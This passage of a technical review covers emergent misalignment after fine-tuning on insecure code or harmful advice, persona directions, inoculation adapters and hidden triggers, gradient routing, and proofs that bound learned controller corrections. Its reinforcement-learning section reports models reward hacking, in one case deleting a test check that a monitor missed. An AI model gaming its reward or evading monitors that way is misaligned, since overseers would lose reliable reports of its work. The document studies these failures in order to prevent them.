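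A restricted residual may therefore still have broad effects. If "behave harmfully" is a simpler change to make than "behave harmfully only when someone asks about medicine", a limit on complexity could favor the broader harmful behavior.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the size of the residual matters by training Qwen2.5-32B, in its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They did two sets of runs, both with the same models and data. One trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on all the linear layers, and the other changed every weight. As a control, they repeated everything with secure answers to the same coding requests. They asked each resulting model eight open-ended questions 100 times, and had another language model grade the responses for alignment and coherence.

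Across four runs of the instruction-tuned model, 3.4% of responses were coherent and misaligned after LoRA fine-tuning (109 of 3,200), compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning (11 of 3,200). For the pretrained model, the rates were 1.8% and 0.06%. The rate after full fine-tuning was at most 0.75% in all five runs, including one used mainly for other experiments. The LoRA rate was higher than that of its secure-code control in four of the five runs, and in the remaining run the instruction-tuned model showed no effect.

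The tenfold difference shrinks to about fourfold once the fully fine-tuned model writes more prose. Full fine-tuning had left it answering most questions in code, which rarely counts as misaligned. With a lower learning rate, it wrote coherent prose more than half the time, and 1.6% of that prose was misaligned, compared with 6.1% for a LoRA run. A difference remained when Drake and Eberstadt ran both methods through the same training script at the same learning rate.

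They then varied the adapter's rank and found that misalignment fell as the rank increased. The table shows the share of misaligned responses from the instruction-tuned model, with one training run per entry.

| Rank | Learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| 8 | not run | 7.4% | not run |
| 32 | not run | 5.1% | not run |
| 64 | 5.1% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

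The middle column of the table suggests that a smaller residual is more dangerous, but this pattern does not hold at every learning rate. At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing from the data and did no harm, while the rank-64 adapter gave 5.1%. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would be worse at every learning rate, and they report that this prediction failed. They now describe the pattern as a dose effect of rank and learning rate together, in which misalignment is highest when the adapter has begun to learn the task and falls as it learns the task better.

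Another measure of a change's size, besides rank, is how far the weights move. Drake and Eberstadt repeated full fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. As they raised the penalty, the model stopped learning to write insecure code, and misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. Limiting this distance did not have the same effect as limiting the rank.

### A direction for misbehavior

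To find out what the adapters had changed, Drake and Eberstadt averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned ones. They call the result the persona direction because they think the base already contains something like a misaligned character that fine-tuning can bring out. LoRA training on insecure code shifted the activations toward this direction, while full fine-tuning shifted them away from it. On a second set of texts, however, both methods shifted the instruction-tuned model's activations away from it, and full fine-tuning shifted them further.

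They tested the direction by taking it from a fine-tuned instruction-tuned model and adding it to the activations of the pretrained model. In a second version, they transferred a direction the opposite way. In both versions, the source and recipient models shared only their pretraining. Over three training runs, 2.8% of responses were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same length. On twenty questions not used to construct the direction, the rates were 6.3% and 3.4%. The transfer therefore works, but weakly, and it produced no misaligned answers in 800 from the untouched instruction-tuned model. A different vector, built by contrasting answers under evil and ethical instructions, produced 11.5% misaligned answers in that model at the same strength.

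Their removal experiment, or ablation, required a model that misbehaved more, so they used one given full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Deleting that model's own persona direction from its activations cut misaligned responses from 21% to 10%, while deleting a random direction left them near 22%. Deleting the direction derived from insecure code did not help. The two experiments therefore support each other less than they seem to, because they concern different directions that overlap only partly. An auditor who checked the medical model for the insecure-code direction would have been looking for the wrong direction.

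That medical model also shows that full fine-tuning does not always prevent misalignment. The table gives the misaligned share after full fine-tuning on each of four datasets, averaged over the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. It also includes a separate rating of how openly harmful each dataset is.

| Dataset | Openly harmful (0–100) | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% |
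| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66 | 6.4% |

LoRA on the medical data gave 25% to 28%, so the choice of method made little difference with this dataset. Training on good medical advice gave 1% or less under either method. The training data had by far the largest effect of everything Drake and Eberstadt varied.

All the main results come from one model family, and most come from one size. When the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models were trained on insecure code, their misalignment rates stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. In Gemma 2 27B, LoRA roughly doubled the rate of insecure code but produced only borderline misalignment, at 1.7% compared with 0.5% for the control.

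### Why a tight limit might favor a persona

A year earlier, Cundy (2025), writing for the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, had proposed an explanation in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* An adapter with few free parameters has little capacity to learn a new mechanism for writing insecure code. It can more easily strengthen something the base already represents, such as the character of a person who would write such code. Cundy compares this to method acting. Drake and Eberstadt reached much the same view and added that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill directly.

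The hypothesis predicts that misalignment peaks at an intermediate adapter rank, because a very small adapter should learn too little to have any effect and a very large one should learn the narrow skill. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs at each, and found a peak near rank 50.

The peak was noisy. The overall misalignment rate was around 2%, and two questions, one asking for a wish and one about making a quick buck, accounted for most of the effect. Other questions showed different patterns. Misalignment was still statistically significant at the highest ranks, although under the hypothesis it should have disappeared there. Cundy also had to compress the models to 4-bit precision above rank 192 and did not have enough memory to run full fine-tuning.

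Among the ranks Drake and Eberstadt tested, misalignment was highest at rank 1, which seems to contradict a peak near 50. Both findings could be right if misalignment rises and then falls as an adapter learns more, as their learning-rate results suggest. The rank at which misalignment peaks would then depend on the learning rate, the number of examples and the model. In that case the peak would be real, but a developer could not use it to look up a safe rank in advance.

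Drake and Eberstadt found some more direct evidence for the hypothesis. They checked eight points during full fine-tuning on insecure code and never found more than 0.75% misaligned responses, even at step 11, when the model still answered mostly in prose. So the model does not seem to go through a misaligned phase while learning the narrow skill. They also measured how quickly the training loss fell when they pushed the original model's activations along the persona direction. On insecure code, the slope was −0.52 along the persona direction and about zero along a random one, so moving toward the persona does make the training data easier to fit.

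But the slope for secure code was −0.37. A shortcut that helps nearly as much with writing secure code cannot by itself explain why only the insecure code led to misalignment. Full fine-tuning also finished with a higher training loss than LoRA, which is odd if its extra freedom had let it find a better solution.

### What counts against the persona account

The medical data are the most obvious problem for the hypothesis, because the model trained on them misbehaved broadly with no limit on the residual. Drake and Eberstadt answer that bad advice is closer to general misbehavior than insecure code is, so a model can learn to misbehave broadly just by fitting the data. They concede that their geometric measure of this distance barely separates the medical data from the code. A measure based on the slope of the loss puts the four datasets in the right order, but a random ordering would also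 be right one time in 24.

To control misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt steered the models away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on the medical data, then removed the steering for the test. Surprisingly, misaligned responses rose from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers think training compensated by pushing harder toward the persona. With the insecure-code adapters, however, deleting the direction during training reduced misalignment, and so did inoculation, which presents the insecure code as something the user asked for.

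In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that harmful fine-tuning brings out a single persona. They fine-tuned six models on harmful datasets and scored their answers to 822 varied prompts. They also used the base model's activations, before fine-tuning, to measure how far each prompt lay from the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. If a model had simply become evil, its answers should be harmful regardless of that distance. When Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

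But the correlation varied widely across the four models. Gemma 3 27B had a correlation of +0.69 under evil instructions, which is a persuasive contrast with fine-tuning. Olmo 3.1 32B showed no such contrast, since its correlation under evil instructions was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning.

Their other results are harder to explain with a single persona. Rewriting a dataset in a different format while keeping its content, for instance turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice, cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. In Olmo, the directions derived from medical advice and from insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical direction lowered it to 1.3%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similar sensitivity to superficial features.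 The researchers found that the length of the responses in the training data largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned adapters almost immediately. After equalizing the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

None of these findings shows that a rank-1 adapter is safe, so the practical point about size still holds, but they do change what an auditor should test. Eight general questions may differ greatly from an adapter's training data, in which case Li and colleagues' evidence suggests that they would understate its effects. The test should therefore include prompts that resemble the training examples. Drake and Eberstadt's secure-code runs suggest a second check. The developer can train another adapter with the same rank, learning rate and number of steps on a harmless version of the data, and the auditor can compare the two.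 This requires one more training run, which takes little compute for a LoRA adapter, and it separates the harm due to the data from the effects of the training procedure itself.

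## Confining unwanted traits to an adapter that is removed

Drake and Eberstadt's results suggest fixing the training data first, but developers can't always do that. They may not know which examples are harmful, or the harmful examples may also teach something they want the model to learn. Several groups have instead tried having the model learn the unwanted trait in a separate set of parameters, which developers delete before release. If this works, the residual the auditor receives contains less of the unwanted trait than the training data did.

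### Asking for the trait during training

An earlier technique needs no extra parameters. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add to the training prompts an instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, then remove the instruction after training. If the training data contain programs that cheat on their tests, the instruction might be "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the technique can suppress one trait and leave another. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals, under the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without the prompt, the model answered in English, but still in capitals.

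The technique works only if a prompt can bring out the trait. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, also found that a fixed training prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, including traits it doesn't mention. When this happens, some of the apparent suppression comes only from testing under a different prompt. Rewording the prompt from one training example to the next reduces the problem.

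### Inoculation adapters

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter. In one experiment, their training data consisted of 5,000 answers recommending dangerous extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to learn to answer in French without picking up emergent misalignment. The method has three steps:

1. Train a first adapter on the unwanted trait alone. Here the data were 5,000 general conversations in which another model had rewritten the answers to be misaligned.
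2. Freeze this adapter, attach it to the base, and train a second adapter on the French sports answers.
3. Detach the first adapter and deploy the base with only the second.

For a single weight matrix, the model in step 2 computes with

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

where training changes only B₂ and A₂, and the deployed model computes with W + B₂A₂.

The first adapter works by making the harmful part of the data easy to predict. Training on example answers pushes up the score of each correct next token with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base gives a harmful word a probability of 0.1, the push is 0.9. If the first adapter has raised the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so training teaches the second adapter little of the harmful trait. The second adapter still has to learn French, because the first doesn't make the French easier to predict.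 The same reasoning fits Drake and Eberstadt's odd result with the medical data, where steering a model away from its misaligned persona during training left it more misaligned once the steering stopped.

Riché and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In most of their setups, attaching the first adapter lowered the loss at the start of the second step. A random adapter of the same magnitude gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave less protection than one trained on the unwanted trait.

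*Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* (Goyal, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to image generators. Developers often teach an adapter to insert a person's face by having it reconstruct a photo of that person, so it also learns to copy the pose and expression. Goyal and colleagues supplied the pose and expression through ControlNet, a separate frozen network that guides the layout of an image, and removed it after training. The error in head pose fell from 16.1 to 12.7, while a rating of how well the images preserved the person's identity stayed at 4.79. They also tried a LoRA adapter that had absorbed the visual style of the training photos. This reduced the pose error to 13.3, but a second identity score fell from 0.715 to 0.671, so some of the wanted ability to preserve identity seems to have been lost too.

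### Comparison with prompting and regularization

Riché and colleagues tested inoculation adapters in nine setups, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each setup paired a wanted trait, such as citing academic sources, with an unwanted one, such as sycophancy or hate speech. Besides inoculation prompting, they tried preventative steering, which adds a steering vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards, and a method that deletes the trait's directions from the activations while the model trains. They also tried KL regularization, which minimizes

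task loss + λ · KL(new model ‖ base),

with the second term computed on neutral conversations so that the model stays close to the base outside the task.

Averaged over the nine setups, the inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most, but the model kept less of the wanted trait than with prompting or preventative steering. KL regularization did worst overall, even though Riché and colleagues picked the best of three values of λ for each setup. That makes sense, since its penalty applies to any change on neutral conversations, including the wanted change.

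The confidence intervals are too wide to say how large the inoculation adapter's advantage over prompting is. The comparison is also uneven in both directions. The researchers expected prompting to struggle in three of the nine setups, but in each of the four emergent-misalignment setups, prompting and preventative steering were scored on the best of three attempts, while the adapter got only one.

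An inoculation adapter can help where inoculation prompting fails, as one of the hard setups shows. Riché and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on 50,000 answers in enciphered French. The cipher moves the first letter of each word seven places along the alphabet, the second eight places and so on, which turns "le" into "sm". The original model couldn't write this cipher on request, so inoculation prompting couldn't elicit it and failed to keep the model from learning it. With an inoculation adapter trained on about 48,000 enciphered answers from another source, the model learned to answer in French without reliably acquiring the cipher, even though it saw no French in plain text during this training.

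### Gates and hidden triggers

The plain adapter loses some of the wanted trait because the second adapter learns that trait partly as something that goes along with the unwanted one, according to *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a post about the work. Riché and colleagues therefore added gates that can turn the first adapter down where it isn't needed. If x is the vector of activations, the first adapter now contributes

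B₁(g(x) ⊙ A₁x),

where g(x) is a learned list of factors between 0 and 1, one for each of the adapter's directions, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A complementary version also scales the second adapter by 1 − g(x).

Both gated versions kept more of the wanted trait, but they did worse when Riché and colleagues tested for hidden triggers, which are system prompts that bring back the unwanted trait without asking for it. In three setups where inoculation prompting was known to leave triggers, the researchers tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant."), copied its sentence structure, shared a keyword with it or mentioned the subject of the training data.

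| Method | Wanted trait kept | Unwanted trait suppressed | Hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | more than with the plain adapter | less than with the plain adapter | many, strong |
| Plain inoculation adapter | least of the adapter versions | most | no new ones |
| Gated | about as much as with preventative steering | more than with preventative steering | a few weak ones, in one setup |
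| Complementary gates | about as much as with ordinary training | about as much as with preventative steering | clear in two setups, weaker than with prompting |

A likely reason is that a partly closed gate blocks some of the trait, so the second adapter has to learn the rest.

Handwritten prompts cover only the triggers people think of, so Riché and colleagues also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each of several models. They pooled the prompts that produced the most harm and tried them on every model. These prompts did not make the plain or gated versions significantly more misaligned than the original model, which the researchers call weak evidence that no triggers remain. However, when a prompt directly asked for the unwanted trait, models trained with inoculation adapters often showed more of it than models trained on clean data did.

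A more distinctive prompt does not seem to solve the trigger problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and taught a 120-billion-parameter model, before its chat training, that unsafe behavior belongs only in contexts marked with that token. They then trained the model on risky advice in contexts marked this way. When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not first been taught about the token. But prompts similar to the training context still brought the misbehavior back, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked better.

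### Sending updates to chosen parameters

An inoculation adapter requires a dataset that shows the unwanted trait by itself. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead needs labels on some of the ordinary training data. In simplified form, each training step changes a block of parameters θₖ by

θₖ ← θₖ − η Σᵢ mᵢₖ ∇Lᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to θₖ, and the mask mᵢₖ determines how much example i may change that block. The whole network still runs on every example. To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to the network, route the labeled examples to them and delete them after training.

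The labels do not have to be complete. Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, " California", to one dimension of a language model's activations. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included the unrouted tokens "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. It matters to an auditor because developers will rarely manage to label every bad example.

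Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much unlabeled data leaks into the parameters that are kept. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, routing the labeled Spanish to parameters they would later delete and leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. The leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though commercial models are far larger. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, have since extended routing to models of up to 5 billion parameters, with several modules that a developer can switch on or off for different users.

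Routing controls where new learning goes, so it can't by itself remove what the base already knows. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge out of a pretrained model and into removable parts. Deleting those parts left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, and a separate cleanup step had to remove the rest. An auditor should likewise expect that removing an adapter from a flawed base will leave behind flaws the base already had.

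### Reinforcement learning with an unreliable monitor

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They asked Qwen3-8B to reach a target number by combining given integers, and to return its solution and the code that tests it. The model could therefore cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor caught the model when it replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed the other kinds of cheating.

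When Ward and colleagues penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating in that way. It learned instead to delete the check on which numbers it had used, which it did in about 26% of its attempts. The monitor missed this, so a developer relying on it would have seen no cheating.

Their alternative, GRAFT, trains two adapters together. Attempts flagged by the monitor update only one, the sacrificial adapter, while all other attempts update both. The reward stays the same, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. With both adapters attached, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the sacrificial adapter, it cheated in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It also solved 79.2% of problems on which it couldn't cheat, up from 60.2%. The routing matters, because the model still cheated about 22% of the time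 when the researchers trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one.

LoRA adapters separated the two behaviors less well than small groups of extra neurons did. Ward and colleagues suggest this is because, when two adapters add Δ₁ and Δ₂ to the same weight matrix, the loss depends only on their sum. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could take any value, every unflagged attempt would change them identically, and the researchers think low-rank adapters have a weaker form of this problem. Suppression is also weaker without labels. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports that starting two adapters from a steering vector, without labeled examples, suppressed about 63% of reward hacking, while methods with labels nearly eliminated it.

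### What an auditor still has to check

The auditor has to test the model as users will get it, with the adapter removed, and look for kinds of misbehavior that the developer's labels did not cover, because absorption may fail for these. In one of Ward and colleagues' small test environments, a model had to add numbers and could earn extra reward by inserting words such as "indeed" and "actually". When the researchers swapped which of these words the monitor could detect, the cheating rate after deletion rose to about 60%. If the auditor has the discarded adapter, running the model with and without it shows how much of the trait the adapter held.

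A trait can be absent from a model's answers and still be easy to restore. Shilov and colleagues tested for this by using routing to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then training the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects from the start. Retraining a model that had undergone a standard unlearning method took only 50 steps. Cloud and colleagues got a weaker result with a larger model, of 0.7 billion parameters. *Gradient routing: masking gradients to localize computation*, a post about their work, reports that after brief retraining on virology, the model's loss on virology text was 0.18 nats higher than before the removal. This is about 20% higher perplexity, compared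 with 3% on other text. Riché and colleagues did not test relearning, so nobody knows how quickly a trait held back by an inoculation adapter would return if a customer fine-tuned the model again.

The wanted skill also needs its own test, because part of it may have ended up in the deleted parameters. Training normally optimizes the model with both parts attached, but users will get it with the sacrificial adapter removed. Ward and colleagues therefore run some training steps with that adapter switched off. Without those steps, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six small environments, though omitting them made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B. Deleting the adapter still lowered Qwen3-8B's performance by 3 to 7 points on other coding problems, under four prompt formats unlike the one used in training.

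## Proving limits on a residual in control systems and small networks

The checks described so far are tests, so they cover only the inputs tried. Control engineers can sometimes prove a limit that holds for every state a machine can reach, regardless of what the learned part learned in training. The proof requires a model of the machine and an exact statement of what the base does.

### How a small correction can undo a stable base

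In residual reinforcement learning, engineers freeze a working controller, the base, and train a network by trial and error to correct its commands. Silver and colleagues' block-pushing arm was an early example. The correction starts at zero, and once training changes it, a proof about the base no longer applies to the whole machine.

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show the problem. Let x be how far a machine has drifted from its target, let u be the controller's command, and suppose that one time step later the drift is

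x′ = 1.2x + u.

With no command, the drift grows by 20% a step. The base controller applies u = −0.7x, which gives x′ = 0.5x. The drift therefore halves at every step, which is enough to prove that the base is stable.

Now add a residual r to the command, so that x′ = 0.5x + r, and clip r so that its size never exceeds 0.1. Then

|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.1.

Starting from a drift of 1, the worst case is 0.6 after one step, then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, approaching 0.2, where the base removes as much drift as the residual can add. The argument works for any residual that stays within the clip, so it doesn't require looking inside the network. But the machine may no longer return to its target. For example, if the network has learned r = 0.6x, clipped at 0.1, even a tiny drift grows until it settles at 0.2.

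Without the clip, the same residual is much worse. Although a correction of 0.6x is always smaller in magnitude than the base's action of −0.7x, it reduces the total command to −0.1x, which gives x′ = 1.1x. The drift grows by 10% a step, or more than tenfold in 25 steps. The proof about the base is still correct, but it assumes a command of −0.7x, which the machine no longer receives.

Limiting the residual in proportion to the drift can recover a guarantee. If |r| ≤ c|x|, then |x′| ≤ (0.5 + c)|x|, and the drift shrinks whenever c is below 0.5. Control theorists call this a small-gain argument. It is sound but crude, since it depends only on the size of the correction. A residual of −0.6x gives x′ = −0.1x, which removes 90% of the drift in one step, yet the limit rules it out along with +0.6x.

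Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, make the same complaint about using small-gain arguments to certify a neural residual. They add that people who use residual reinforcement learning usually don't enforce stability at all. Researchers have tried at least three ways of doing better, each relying on a different assumption.

### Projecting the weights back into a safe set

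One remedy is to replace any unsafe training update to the residual's weights with the nearest safe one. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, start from a frozen controller that has a Lyapunov function, a number V computed from the state that provably falls at every step until the system reaches its target. For the drifting machine, V = |x| works because the base reduces it by 0.5|x| at each step.

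They require the combined controller to keep at least a set fraction of the base's reduction in V. If the fraction is one fifth, the combined controller must reduce |x| by at least 0.1|x| per step. A residual of cx therefore passes if |0.5 + c| ≤ 0.9, or −1.4 ≤ c ≤ 0.4. The helpful residual −0.6x meets this condition and the harmful 0.6x does not, whereas the small-gain limit gives the same result for both.

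The condition concerns behavior, whereas training changes weights, so the researchers need a link between the two. They write g(θ) for a safety measure that must stay at or below zero when the weights are θ, and assume that for a small change Δ,

g(θ + Δ) ≤ g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ + (ℓ/2)‖Δ‖²,

where ℓ limits how sharply g can curve. They can't calculate the gradient ∇g directly. Instead they run the controller in simulation with several recent weight changes, record g each time, and use the results to estimate how far the weights can safely move. If the proposed change goes too far, they solve a small optimization problem to find the closest acceptable combination of recent changes. Its difficulty depends on the number of samples and safety measures, not on the number of weights. Since every update begins and ends with safe weights, the controller should remain safe throughout training.

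In practice, the guarantee is weaker than the theorem. Nobody can compute ℓ exactly for a neural network, so Cao, Borrelli and Joa start from the steepest change they have observed and raise the estimate whenever a candidate fails its simulated runs. The theorem also requires the Lyapunov condition to hold at every state in a region, but the algorithm checks only a chosen set of dangerous scenarios. In their simplest experiment, a network's output had to stay between −1.4 and 1.4 for every input from −3 to 3, and they enforced this at 64 evenly spaced inputs. The trained curve followed its target and flattened out at the limit, but this check would miss a narrow spike between two of the 64 points. The result falls short of the standard that seL4 meets because the researchers have tested the theorem's premises but not proved them.

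Their second experiment is closer to an auditor's concerns because the training signal was deliberately harmful. The base controller could bring a moving mass to rest at a target, and the researchers trained the residual to imitate an "expert" they had made aggressive and erratic. The combined controller moved toward the expert's behavior but could still stabilize the mass over the region where the base could, although the expert failed over a substantial part of that region. Unlike an inoculation adapter, projection requires no sample of the unwanted trait, but it needs a numerical measure of safety that someone can evaluate after every update. For a mass on a track, that measure can be calculated from position and velocity.

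### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers can also leave the residual unrestricted and take control away from it when necessary. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor tracks the machine's state. The learned controller acts while the state is well inside a region from which a simple backup controller can recover. The backup takes over near the edge of that region.

The backup controller has to take over early enough to keep the machine within its limit. Suppose the drifting machine must never exceed |x| = 1, and the learned controller makes the drift grow by 10% a step. If the backup, u = −0.7x, takes over at 0.9, the drift can reach at most 0.99 before the backup starts halving it. If it takes over at 0.95, the drift can reach 1.045, which breaks the limit even if the backup works perfectly. So the engineer can ignore most of what the learned controller does, but has to know how far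 it can move the machine between two checks.

In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with plain residual learning, in which a network adds corrections to a fixed safe controller and nothing limits the sum. In the four simulated tasks, a cart had to balance a pole without moving more than half a meter from the center, an insulin controller had to keep blood glucose within a range, a quadrotor had to stay inside a box, and a four-legged robot had to cross uneven ground without falling or jumping too high. The table gives the average number of safety violations over five runs.

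| Task | Learning without a base | Plain residual | Switching to a backup | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 74.4 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Blood glucose | 24.4 | 47.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor | 2,437.2 | 1,258.8 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,895.6 | 522.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Plain residual learning broke the limits on every task, even though its base was a safe controller. It had fewer violations than learning from scratch on three tasks and more on the glucose task, though that increase may be chance, since the standard deviation across runs was 85. Task scores would not have revealed the violations. On the cart and pole, the plain residual scored 477.6 with an average of 16 violations, while AutoSafe, the researchers' own method, scored 477.7 with none.

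Switching to a backup did far better but did not eliminate violations on the two robots. The researchers write the true dynamics as a known linear part plus an unknown nonlinear part, but they design and certify the backup for a linear model. For that model, they find a matrix P such that V = sᵀPs, where s is the state, falls whenever the backup is running. A linear system that starts in the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 therefore stays there under the backup. The simulated quadrotor is not linear, and it also moves between control steps. Either could explain the remaining violations, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

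AutoSafe replaces the abrupt switch with a blend. The machine executes

(1 − λ) · learned action + λ · backup action,

where λ rises from 0 deep inside the safe region to 1 at its edge. Unlike a plain residual, the learned part therefore loses all its influence exactly where it could do the most harm. The learned part does affect how early the blend begins, through a trained number p between 1 and 25. Halfway to the edge, the backup has 38% of the weight if p is 1, and less than a thousandth of a percent if p is 25. In the cart experiments, p rose when the task's target differed from the backup's, so training learned to delay the backup. A fixed rule still sets λ to 1 at the edge, and an auditor should make sure that no update can alter that rule.

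The zeros in the last column also depend on the value of V at which the backup takes full control. For the two robots, that value was 0.5. When it was 1, AutoSafe averaged one violation on each robot. At a more cautious 0.25, ordinary switching had no violations either. The extreme setting keeps the backup permanently in control, which is safe but makes the system nearly useless, with AutoSafe's quadrotor score falling from 741 to 10.

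A backup can also hide the fact that a residual has not learned to be safe. Whenever the backup acts, the outcome no longer depends on what the network proposed, so the network learns little in the most dangerous states. Cao, Zhao and colleagues gave the cart a target 10 or 20 centimeters from the point the backup steered it to. Under ordinary switching, the share of steps on which the backup intervened stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. An auditor should count interventions as well as violations, because a system with no violations but constant interventions is relying entirely on its backup and on the simplified model behind the backup's certificate.

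### Giving the residual only what the model did not predict

The correction of 0.6x was dangerous because it formed a loop in which the residual increased the drift and the larger drift produced a larger correction. The Youla parameterization, a technique from the 1970s (also called Youla–Kučera, after its two independent inventors), breaks this loop by changing what the residual can observe.

The engineer adds a model that predicts each measurement from the previous state and command. Barbara and colleagues call the difference between measurement and prediction a "surprise". The residual receives only the surprises, and it must be stable so that its output dies away once the surprises stop.

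To apply this to the drifting machine, add an outside disturbance w, such as a gust of wind:

x′ = 1.2x + u + w.

The model predicts 1.2x + u, so the surprise is exactly w. Let the residual be q times the latest surprise. The drift then follows

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + wₜ + q·wₜ₋₁.

The system is now stable with q = 0.6, the value that caused the runaway earlier. If the disturbances stop, so does the residual, and the drift halves at every step as before. The residual can still affect x, but the model predicts any change it causes, so that change never comes back as an input.

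The choice of q affects performance. Suppose that no disturbance exceeds 0.1. In the long run, the base alone keeps the drift within 0.2, and adding the residual with q = 0.6 widens this limit to 0.32. With q = −0.5, the limit falls to 0.1, because the residual cancels the half of each disturbance that the base would have left behind. With q = 100, the drift can reach 20.2. The system is still technically stable, but it would be unsafe if the machine stood two meters from a wall. Stability guarantees only that the drift stays finite and eventually dies away, so an auditor who needs a particular limit has to calculate it separately.

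The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the true system is x′ = 1.3x + u + w but the engineer predicts 1.2x + u, every surprise includes an extra 0.1x, which feeds the drift back into the residual. The base alone still works, giving x′ = 0.6x, and adding a residual does no serious damage if q is below 4 and not very negative. But with q = 5 the drift grows by about 7% a step, although the same residual would be stable if the model were exact.

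For linear systems, the Youla parameterization guarantees stability without ruling out any stabilizing controller. Given one stabilizing controller, an engineer can write every other one as that controller plus a stable residual that takes prediction errors as input. The helpful correction of −0.6x has an equivalent in this form, but the harmful 0.6x does not.

Barbara and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear systems. For the residual they use recurrent equilibrium networks, a type of neural network that is stable for any setting of its trainable parameters, so ordinary training can't produce an unstable one. Because a learned controller will meet conditions it did not see in training, they want any two runs with the same inputs to converge wherever they started, which is a stronger requirement than returning to one resting point. They prove this convergence for nonlinear systems whose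 sensors reveal the whole state, and for linear systems whose sensors reveal only part of it. When a nonlinear system is only partly sensed, unknown disturbances can prevent convergence, leaving a weaker guarantee that the effect of those disturbances stays bounded.

Their method needs a base controller and a predictor that already work over the whole operating range, and for many robots nobody has these. Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers*, asks for much less. The base is a linear controller designed for the system's behavior near its resting point, which is how engineers often begin anyway. Furieri proves that adding a suitable stable residual always gives a controller that is locally exponentially stable, meaning that for some positive numbers c, k and λ,

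‖x(t)‖ ≤ k‖x(0)‖e^(−λt) whenever ‖x(0)‖ < c.

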